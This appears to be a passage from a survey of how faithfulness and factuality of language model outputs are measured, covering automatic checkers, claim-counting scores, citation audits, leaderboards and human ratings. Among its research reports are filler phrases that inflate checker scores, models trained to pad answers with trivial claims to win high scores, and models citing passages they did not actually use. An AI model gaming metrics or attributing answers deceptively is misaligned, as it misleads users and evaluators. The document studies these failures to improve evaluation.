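The researchers then compared pairs of systems and measured how often each score matched human ratings of which system was more faithful. They repeated the test on the best systems available at the time, which were highly faithful but copied little from the source.

| Score | All pairs | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
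|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Checker trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Neither FactCC nor DAE did better than density on all pairs, and both did worse than chance among the best systems. The bottom row shows the researchers' own checker. During training, a second component predicted a summary's density from the checker's internal representation, and the training adjusted the representation to make this prediction harder. The resulting checker ranked the best systems more accurately, but 59% is not much better than chance, and the group contains only some of the 16 systems.

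Durmus and colleagues found similar shortcuts in scores for chatbot replies. On TopicalChat, a set of conversations on broad topics, a simple combination of a reply's perplexity and length correlated better with human ratings of quality than any of the trained scores. For replies that should follow a Wikipedia passage, word overlap with the passage beat an entailment-based checker.

More recent checkers have some of the same weaknesses. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, examined QuestEval, SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, the trained checker UniEval, and a prompted GPT-4o-mini. They first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone. These features included the overlap of word pairs with the source, the share of names that also occur in the source, the share of new words, and how much shorter the summary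 was than the source.

The network sorted the test summaries by difficulty. A summary was easy if the network labelled it correctly with high confidence, hard if the network labelled it incorrectly without being especially unsure, and medium otherwise. All six checkers did best on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC did much worse on the other two groups. The trained checkers and GPT-4o-mini declined less on the medium summaries but also did poorly on the hard ones. Mistakes in the human labels could explain part of the drop on the hard summaries, because a summary with a wrong human label is likely to end up in that group.

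Godbole and Jia found the same dependence on wording in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three versions of MiniCheck. In summaries and long answers, these checkers caught only about half of the unsupported sentences that shared many word pairs with the source. They were also more likely to reject a supported sentence if it shared few word pairs. This is a milder form of ROUGE's problem with Outputs A and B, but it still penalises models that paraphrase the source.

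### Corrections, harmless edits and filler

A more direct test is to edit a summary and see how a checker's score changes. Ramprasad and Wallace took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model make edits that should not affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing, substituting synonyms, reordering sentences or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. A good checker's score should rise after the corrections and barely change after the other edits.

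QuestEval's scores showed no meaningful improvement after corrections. For the other checkers except GPT-4o-mini, adding an irrelevant sentence from the source often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. This can happen when a checker averages over sentences, because a well-supported sentence raises the average. Adding a copied sentence with a support of 1 to the court summary above raises its average from 0.52 to 0.68, although the false claim about the opponents remains. One could defend the higher score because a larger share of the summary is now faithful, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know whether the summary contains an error.

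MiniCheck and UniEval also often gave lower scores when an edit added a "not" without changing the meaning. GPT-4o-mini was the only checker whose scores consistently rose after corrections and stayed fairly stable under harmless edits. Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked the edits, so a few may have introduced errors.

They then tried to raise scores without adding information. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in each checker's highest-scoring summaries and found phrases such as "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. Adding one of these phrases to a summary raised the scores of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by about 0.10 to 0.15, roughly as much as a real correction. Submitting only the phrase, without a summary, raised them by more than 0.2.

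Some individual cases are far more extreme, though Ramprasad and Wallace picked them for effect:

| Checker | Original text | Score | Score with filler added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition. | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | Water exhibits a phenomenon known as "structural memory." | 0.005 | 0.49 |

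In the SummaC and AlignScore cases, the filler would turn a rejection into an acceptance at a cut-off of 0.5. For most of the trained and entailment checkers, adding filler raised scores at least as much as switching from a small model such as Llama-7B to GPT-4 or Gemini, but it hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores.

A developer might object that nobody writes summaries like this, so the checkers never learned to handle them. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present these checkers as suitable for any document and summary. The objection is stronger for the incomplete phrase "the document discusses" than for the irrelevant source sentence, which an ordinary summary could easily contain.

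### Checkers that rely on their own knowledge

Filler affects prompted models less, but their outside knowledge can interfere with judging what the source supports. If a judge model learned in training that the court lifted the ban, it might rate Output A above Output B even though the article supports only Output B.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini for this with ConflictBank, a dataset of facts from Wikipedia. Each fact has a false version and an altered article that supports that version. When the article was true, the model scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in only 0.2% of cases. When the article was altered and the unsupported summary was factually correct, it did so in about 3% of cases. The average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries also shrank significantly.

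The paper concludes that GPT models often fall back on their own knowledge, but a 3% reversal rate only weakly supports "often". The smaller gap affects more cases because it makes any cut-off less reliable. Summaries of fiction, disputed claims or events after the model's training seem most at risk.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, studied a similar conflict with newer judges. Nine open-weight models turned small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak people, places and events into sentences in four languages. The facts came in true, fictional and counterfactual versions. The researchers scored 648 of the outputs by hand for faithfulness, from 1 to 5, and measured how well several judge models agreed with these scores. They used a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They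 had tuned the judges' prompt on 540 of the scored outputs and kept the other 108 for a separate check.

| Judge | Agreement, 540 outputs used for tuning | Agreement, 108 held-out outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the annotators but was too expensive to run on the full set of about 100,000 outputs. On matched items, Kimi K3 scored sentences from counterfactual facts 0.05 points lower than those from true facts, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.18 points lower. Most of the gap in DeepSeek's scores probably came from the judge, but with those scores alone, the researchers would have concluded that the generating models distort counterfactual facts.

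Even Kimi's small difference may be an artefact. Kimi scored true facts 0.35 points higher than the annotators did but counterfactual ones only 0.16 points higher, a gap about four times the effect it measured. Disbelief doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the judges were poor at recognising which sentences were counterfactual, and neither marked down the ones it took for counterfactual noticeably more than the annotators did.

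This doesn't contradict the ConflictBank result. Kochelka and colleagues chose obscure local facts, so the judges probably had little knowledge to conflict with the input, whereas models are trained on a great deal of Wikipedia. The researchers made all the hand labels themselves, and none of them speaks Upper Sorbian, one of the four languages.

### Comparing systems with an imperfect checker

Developers often use a checker to estimate how many errors a system makes, or to choose between two systems. Two checkers with the same accuracy can give quite different answers. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to expert questions, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy, but its two rates were nearly swapped.

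The formula y = T·x + F·(1 − x) shows how this changes a measured score. If 80% of a system's claims are supported, GPT-4-turbo, with T = 0.68 and F = 0.47, would accept 64% of all its claims. If Bespoke-MiniCheck's rates were exactly reversed, it would accept 49%. The two checkers would therefore understate the share of supported claims by 16 and 31 percentage points.

Godbole and Jia also tested whether checkers find the same errors. Averaged over all the data, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck had almost equal balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. But on 5 of the 14 datasets (the benchmark's 11, with one split into four), fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one checker were flagged by both. A developer who studies the flagged claims to learn where a system goes wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the checker.

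The errors grow when claims are combined into complete answers. On a set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2. Counting a summary as faithful only if every sentence was supported increased these errors to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

Rankings were somewhat more robust. Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems on the eight datasets with outputs from six systems. GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck 20%, either by finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none or by missing one that the labels showed. No checker reversed a significant difference. A large gap between two systems is therefore more trustworthy than a small one or either system's exact error rate.

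Adjusting the cut-off can make a checker's estimates of the error rate more accurate. On business descriptions that models had written from Yelp data, Bespoke-MiniCheck's estimates were off by 15.4 points on average. Choosing the cut-off that gave the most accurate estimate for one labelled system reduced the average error on the other systems to 6.0 points. Choosing the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy instead raised it to 19.3 points, so a cut-off that classifies individual claims more accurately can give a less accurate estimate of the error rate.

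### Hallucination leaderboards in 2026

Vectara's leaderboard ranks models by how often their summaries of the same set of articles score below 0.5 on HHEM, the threshold below which Vectara counts a summary as a hallucination. The original test had 1,000 articles, and models' scores had begun to cluster at the top. The current version has over 7,700, including longer texts on law, medicine and finance, according to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, a summary of the company's announcement. Vectara doesn't publish the articles, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

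AI CERTs, a certification company, dates the new set to November 2025 and gives 3.3% as the lowest hallucination rate at that time. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reproduces the May 2026 results, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 10.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%. Surprisingly, the small Haiku model has a lower rate than the much larger Opus.

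With 7,700 articles, chance alone should move each rate by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Errors by HHEM could matter much more. If it wrongly flagged two or three more of every 100 faithful summaries from Opus than from Haiku, that would be enough to produce the whole gap. This could happen if Opus paraphrases more, given the bias that Godbole and Jia found in other checkers. Only human labels on both models' summaries could show whether HHEM's errors explain the gap.

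Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, compared the company's leaderboard with a ranking of ten older models based on FaithBench's human labels. The leaderboard's order differed from the human-label ranking on 16 of the 45 pairs of models, and FaithJudge's differed on six. The comparison probably favours FaithJudge because it graded the same articles as the annotators, while the leaderboard used a larger set.

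HHEM may also miss many errors. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* (2026), a page on a benchmark-results site, lists a Vectara detector with 100% precision and 26.9% recall. Every answer it flagged contained a hallucination, but it found only about a quarter of the answers that had one. The best method in the table, RT4CHART, had 84.5% precision and 71.8% recall. The table doesn't give the version of Vectara's detector, so the detector's figures may not apply to the commercial version behind the leaderboard.

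Other leaderboards use different judges. FACTS Grounding combines the verdicts of three language models to limit any one model's bias towards its own outputs, and Galileo's index relies on GPT-4o. AI CERTs notes that different models top different leaderboards because the mix of tasks varies. A buyer would do better to check a sample of each candidate model's outputs on documents like their own.

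## Counting supported claims and citations

The checkers in the previous section compare an output with a document the evaluator already has, but many outputs have no such document. If a user asks for a biography of the judge who wrote the court's ruling, a model may answer from memory with thirty facts, some right and some wrong. Evaluators usually split such an answer into single claims, look each one up, and report the share that the evidence supports. They score citations by a similar count.

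### From a biography to a percentage

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the procedure that later methods adapted:

1. A language model splits the text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. For each claim, a search retrieves passages from a knowledge source, which was Wikipedia in their tests.
3. A second model decides whether the passages support the claim, much as an entailment checker would.

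If the text contains N claims and the source supports S of them, then

factual precision = S / N

A model's FActScore is the average of this share over all the prompts it answered. Splitting allows partial credit, which is useful because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the study mixed supported and unsupported information.

Min and colleagues first had annotators check biographies of 183 people against English Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people most common in training data to 16% for the rarest. All three systems made more errors late in a biography than early, so a test with short answers would miss some of their mistakes.

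These scores count claims irrelevant to the prompt as unsupported. Excluding them would raise Perplexity's score to about 85% and ChatGPT's to about 65%, so a good part of Perplexity's shortfall came from irrelevant claims.

The automated version estimated a model's overall score with an error rate below 2%. Its error rate on individual claims is probably higher, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out in the overall score.

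SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with the person's name, and drops claims that don't bear on the question. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE still extracted statements that nobody could check or would need to, such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about specific events or states and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. In 360 comparisons of the two methods' lists of claims, annotators preferred SAFE's only 26 times.

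VeriScore is still used, but it is slow. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 as the main measure of factuality. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, calculate that a typical answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims and requires about 60 model calls and searches, which take around 100 seconds. They trained a small model to do everything except the searching in one pass. It was 6.6 times faster, and its scores for individual answers correlated at 0.80 with VeriScore's. The small model is a proxy for another proxy, since it learned from VeriScore's labels, and it probably inherited some of their errors.

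### Unsupported claims that may be true

All these methods are meant to measure factuality, but they count the claims that search results support. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%, sometimes because the claim was too vague. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims had evidence against them.

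FActScore has a similar problem. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that three were annotation errors and seven had failed because Wikipedia didn't mention something it presumably would have mentioned if true. One of the seven claims was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. A model that writes about obscure people may therefore lose points for true statements, which could explain part of ChatGPT's fall from 80% to 16%.

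### Padding an answer with easy claims

Suppose the judge's biography contains ten claims, and the source supports seven of them. Its factual precision is 7/10, or 0.70. If the model adds ten trivially true claims, such as "She is a person" and "She has had a career", precision rises to 17/20, or 0.85, even though the three errors remain and the reader learns nothing new.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that this works in practice. They trained models to produce obvious or repetitive statements, and these models easily scored over 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge. In principle, repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would earn a perfect score.

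Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before anyone looks them up. First, it gives each claim c a weight for how informative it is:

w(c) = −log P(c | generic statements)

The generic statements hold for any subject, such as "X is a person" or "X exists". A claim has a weight of 0 if these statements make it certain, and 4.6 if they leave it with a probability of 1%. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, provided that no claim in the set implies another. It also limits how many claims the splitter may have made up. Only the selected claims count towards the score, so the padded biography's score should go back to about 0.70.

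Core can't remove padding that is easy to guess but not generic. "She studied law" is a safe guess about any judge, but it doesn't follow from her being a person, so Core would keep it unless the evaluator had added it to the generic statements. Jiang and colleagues tested whether padding stops raising scores. They did not test whether Core's scores match human judgements of factuality, which they consider hard to collect.

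### Adding a recall term

Factual precision also rewards brevity. A biography with one safe fact scores 1.00. SAFE and VeriScore counter this by combining precision P with a recall term R:

P = S / N

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full recall. VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims in all the models' answers to the same kind of prompt. With K = 10, the judge's biography would score as follows:

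| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | P | R | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe fact | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Original biography | 7 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Original plus ten trivial claims | 17 | 20 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The recall term penalizes the one-fact answer, but it also increases the reward for padding. The ten trivial claims now raise the model's score by 22 points instead of 15. VeriScore's extractor would probably skip the silliest of them, but not well-known facts that the user didn't ask for. Recall here only measures whether the answer contains enough true claims, so ten facts about the judge's hobbies would count toward it.

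The score also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding a few wordy models might raise K to 14, which would lower the original biography's score from 0.70 to 0.58. Rajendhran and colleagues calculate recall from all claims instead of only the supported ones (N/K), which would give the same biography 0.82 at the original K. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare even when both report F1@K.

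### Weighting claims by importance

FActScore gives every claim the same weight. If someone asks how many planets the solar system has, a model can answer "nine" and still get a high score by adding correct details about Venus and Jupiter.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much such an error matters to the score. GPT-4o wrote paragraph-length answers to 6,733 queries. It then made two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information changed. In one example, Geronimo became a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. GPT-4o also labelled each claim as vital, okay or less important, which allowed the researchers to score the vital claims separately. These are the results for questions with a single answer:

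| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital claims with support | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

A wrong answer to the question lowered FActScore by only six points, because the average answer contained about 22 claims. Precision on vital claims fell by 24 points. The measure in the bottom row caught about nine in ten of the falsified answers, but it also flagged 45% of the originals. A developer would have to read many flagged answers, even though some of those originals must have contained real mistakes.

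None of these measures changes much when a fact is missing, since they only cover what the answer contains. Detecting omissions requires a separate list of what a good answer should include. When GPT-4o removed the key fact from answers, the share lacking at least one vital item on such a list rose from 54% to 68%, a modest rise given that every altered answer had lost the one thing the user asked for.

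Importance is also harder to define for open-ended requests. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a judge's birthplace matters more than her best-known ruling. The bottom-row measure separated falsified answers from originals much less clearly on such prompts (74% against 53%). The paper leaves open how much each claim should count. GPT-4o wrote, altered, ranked and checked the answers, so the results may look tidier than they would with a mix of models or with human readers.

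### The score depends on the splitter

A sentence has no fixed number of claims. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so the sentence is partly right. Its factual precision can be anything from 0 to 1:

| How the splitter divides the sentence | Supported | Score |
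|---|---|---|
| Mathematician / philosopher / food critic / French | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| French mathematician / philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0.00 |
| Mathematician (it misses the rest) | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |

A splitter can also produce claims that the original sentence doesn't make, such as that Babbage was a dancer, and these count against the model that wrote the sentence. The researchers ran several splitting methods on the same biographies by 12 models. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography that followed from the text ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, and the FActScores also changed.

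Finer splitting isn't always better. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) gave one small model the splitting prompts from FActScore and VeriScore, then verified the resulting claims with the same checker. On single sentences from ChatGPT's biographies, FActScore's prompt produced 11.1 claims per sentence and led to 72.6% balanced accuracy, while VeriScore's produced 2.9 and led to 82.3%.

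This is probably partly because the test accepts a sentence only if every claim in it passes. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, a true sentence has a 94% chance of passing when split into three claims but only an 80% chance when split into eleven. Very coarse splitting also causes problems, because the checker then has to judge several facts at once. An evaluator comparing two models should at least use the same splitter, checker and knowledge source for both.

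### Citation recall and precision

Search assistants attach references to their answers, which allows an evaluator to compare each sentence with the pages it cites. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures:

- Citation recall is the share of sentences about the world that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Two citations that each support only part of it both count if they cover the whole sentence together.

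Suppose an assistant writes three sentences about the court's ruling. The first has three citations, one of which supports it. The second has one citation, which supports it, and the third has none. Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 0.67. Two of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 0.50. An assistant that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

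Liu and colleagues audited four assistants in February and March 2023, using 1,450 queries for each. Annotators rated every answer for fluency and usefulness before they checked its citations. The answers averaged 4.48 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness on a five-point scale. However, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

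| Assistant | Usefulness (out of 5) | Citation recall | Citation precision | Similarity to cited pages (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% | 28.6 |

YouChat was rated the most useful, although its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine. The paper reports a correlation of −0.96 between usefulness and citation precision. The averages in the table give the same value, so the correlation appears to have been calculated from only four data points.

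Liu and colleagues attribute it to copying. A sentence copied from a web page is supported by that page but may not answer the question. When they asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. This explanation fits Bing Chat better than the other systems, since Perplexity copied the least and still had the second-highest precision.

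These were early products, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The audit measured whether a reader could verify an answer, not whether the answer was true. If a newspaper misreported the ruling and an answer repeated the error, a citation to that newspaper would count as full support.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation is unfaithful if the page supports the statement but played no part in producing it. Citation recall and precision can't detect this. Some systems write the answer and then look for supporting pages, so their citations are unfaithful by design. When a model produces the answer and citations together, a reader can't tell whether the citations are faithful.

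Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that faithful citations should meet. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or get it from somewhere else, such as another document. If someone adds irrelevant material to the input and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. They tested the second condition on Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents:

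1. The model answers a question from five documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers again. If it now cites the altered document for that phrase, they take this as a sign of post-rationalization, in which a model settles on an answer first and then searches the documents for matching words.

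The result depended on which document Wallat and colleagues altered. Command R+ cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it was relevant but previously uncited, in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and in 12% when it was a random document. They summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. That overstates the result, because the experiment measures how often planted words lead the model to cite a document, and documents in ordinary use have no planted words.

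### The 2026 reproduction

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

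They also added a control, which measures how often the model would have cited the passage anyway:

attributable rate = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | nothing planted)

For a passage that the model had not cited before, the second term, the control rate, is zero. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and a model that always picks its most likely next word will then repeat its original answer. The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting a citation anywhere in the answer gives a rate of 79% to 90% for these passages, but this is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations, because the control rate is 100%. Counting only citations attached to the original claim gives attributable rates of 11% to 20%.

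Khan and Bhuyan's main measure uses retrieved passages that the answer had not cited. They ran it on the base model and on three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers:

| Questions from | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
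| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The paper reports a rate of roughly one in seven for the base model on Wikipedia-based questions. This fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven, and the pooled rate for the three is about one in eight. The rate on RAGTruth is far lower, and the study found no explanation for this, so a rate from one dataset doesn't describe a model in general.

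Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement, which is unsurprising because the agents' reward did not depend on whether they cited the right passage. The only statistically significant change was R-Search's increase on RAGTruth, from 2.9% to 5.9%. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a small improvement remains possible.

The test conditions may also have disadvantaged the agents. They had learned to run their own searches over several turns, but here each had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for the base model. A model that skips harder questions might get a flattering rate on the rest.

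### Why one study found 57% and the other 14%

Both figures come from the Natural Questions dataset (NQ) and from retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited. The new control doesn't explain the gap, because it is zero for these passages.

Filtering explains some of the difference between 57% and 14%. Wallat and colleagues counted only the cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the second answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. If none of the excluded cases had involved the planted words, including them would lower the 57% to between 36% and 40%, still well above 14%.

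The results for random documents are much closer, at 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for the Qwen model on NQ. If matching words generally affected one model more than the other, the gap would probably have appeared there too. It seems specific to relevant documents, and two differences in the set-up could explain it. Command R+ first predicts which documents are relevant, which may screen out random ones before the planted words have any effect. It can also attach several citations to one phrase, so it can cite the altered document and still cite the original. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so their model could cite the altered document only by dropping a good source. Neither study tested these explanations. Running both citation formats on the same model would be a simple test.

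A moved citation may not always be unfaithful, either. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage does contain words from the claim, and that their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. A model that cites the altered passage could be following instructions clumsily. They didn't check any flagged cases by hand to see how often this explanation applies.

The test can also make the opposite error and pass a model that never used the passage it cites. This could happen if the model knew from training who played the Joker and kept citing the passage about Ledger throughout. Changing the actor's name in that passage would be a better way to catch this. That change corresponds to the first of Wallat and colleagues' conditions, which neither study tested.

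## Human ratings and preferences

Developers who distrust automatic scores can ask people which answers they prefer. People judge paraphrases and answers to open-ended questions far better than word-overlap metrics do, and some of the best-known leaderboards rank models by human votes. But an overall rating mainly measures how much a reader liked an answer. An error lowers the rating only if the reader notices it and cares about it.

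### From votes to a ranking

Chat products often collect a thumbs up or down after an answer. Researchers more often ask for a score, usually from 1 to 5, or show two answers side by side and ask which is better. Scores can be unstable. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again soon after. It adds that some studies have found people more consistent when choosing between two options.

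Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023, relies on such choices. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading standard.

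The usual way to turn these votes into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every language model a score ξ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A fitting procedure then finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Suppose models A and B meet 200 times, and voters prefer A 120 times, prefer B 60 times and declare 20 ties. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) treats a tie as half a win for each side, which gives A 130 wins out of 200, or 65%. The gap between the scores is then

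ξ_A − ξ_B = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

Leaderboards often use the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, A leads by 400 · log₁₀(0.65 / 0.35), or about 108 points.

The model also predicts results between opponents that have not been compared directly. If B beats C at odds of 2 to 1, A should beat C at odds of 1.86 × 2, or 3.7 to 1, which is 79% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that such estimates depend on an unbiased sample of comparisons and on a chain of comparisons linking every model to every other.

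A Bradley-Terry score measures a model only relative to other models. If models A and B both misreport a court's ruling and A writes better prose, A will probably win the vote and gain points.

### Why readers credit fluent text

A rater who sees "On Tuesday the court lifted the ban" and "Judges kept the prohibition in place" without the source article can't tell which is right, and has to guess or go by style. The first sentence is more specific and reads just as well. A rater without medical training is in much the same position when judging an answer about drug doses, even with the source at hand.

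Psychologists have found that people also rely on style when they could check the facts. People are more likely to believe statements that are easy to take in, an ease known as processing fluency. Elangovan and colleagues review this research and list repetition, clear presentation and a familiar accent among the things that make a statement seem truer. They connect it with the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgements of separate qualities. A reader who finds a text well written may therefore also rate it as accurate and complete.

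In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) observed something like a reverse halo effect. They hid some outputs that a model had written for a different prompt among those they gave to raters. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. They did so even though irrelevance doesn't make a statement false and they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

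Research on models in medicine seems exposed to this problem. In a sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals, Elangovan and colleagues found that nine measured factual correctness and completeness with rating scales based on readers' perceptions. They recommend splitting texts into single facts and checking each one, as the claim-counting methods do.

### Which errors lower a rating

Hosking and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error reduced an output's overall score. Crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for these errors, while a separate group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. The outputs were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four 2023 models and from human writers.

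Refusing a reasonable request lowered the scores the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt had much less influence, even though a summary that misrepresents its prompt is unfaithful to its source. A developer who relied on these scores would therefore learn more about a model's refusals than about its fabrications.

Those weights cover only the errors that crowdworkers noticed. In a second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that told the models to write either cautiously or assertively. They compared the crowd's error marks with their own careful checks of a smaller sample, leaving out refusals. The table gives the share of outputs with each kind of error:

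| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresents the prompt, crowd | Misrepresents the prompt, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. Even if every factual error the crowd reported was real, the crowd caught only about one in eleven of the factual errors in the assertive outputs, compared with more than half in the cautious ones.

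The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per instruction, so each factual error rate is based on just 6 to 14 bad outputs. The apparent rise in real errors with assertiveness could be due to chance. The gap between the crowd's judgments and the researchers' is much harder to dismiss, although the researchers were testing their own hypothesis.

The crowdworkers had access to Wikipedia and Google and were instructed to look facts up, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs. At the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour, that covers less than three minutes to check two texts for seven kinds of error. They probably missed some errors because they had too little time, not because they were swayed by confident prose, but lack of time doesn't explain why they missed more errors in the assertive outputs.

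An easy way to improve overall ratings is to ask raters about specific errors first. Raters who had looked for such errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than other raters' scores did.

### Imitating ChatGPT's style

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found a wider gap between ratings and knowledge. They trained small open models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitators' outputs with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitator's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

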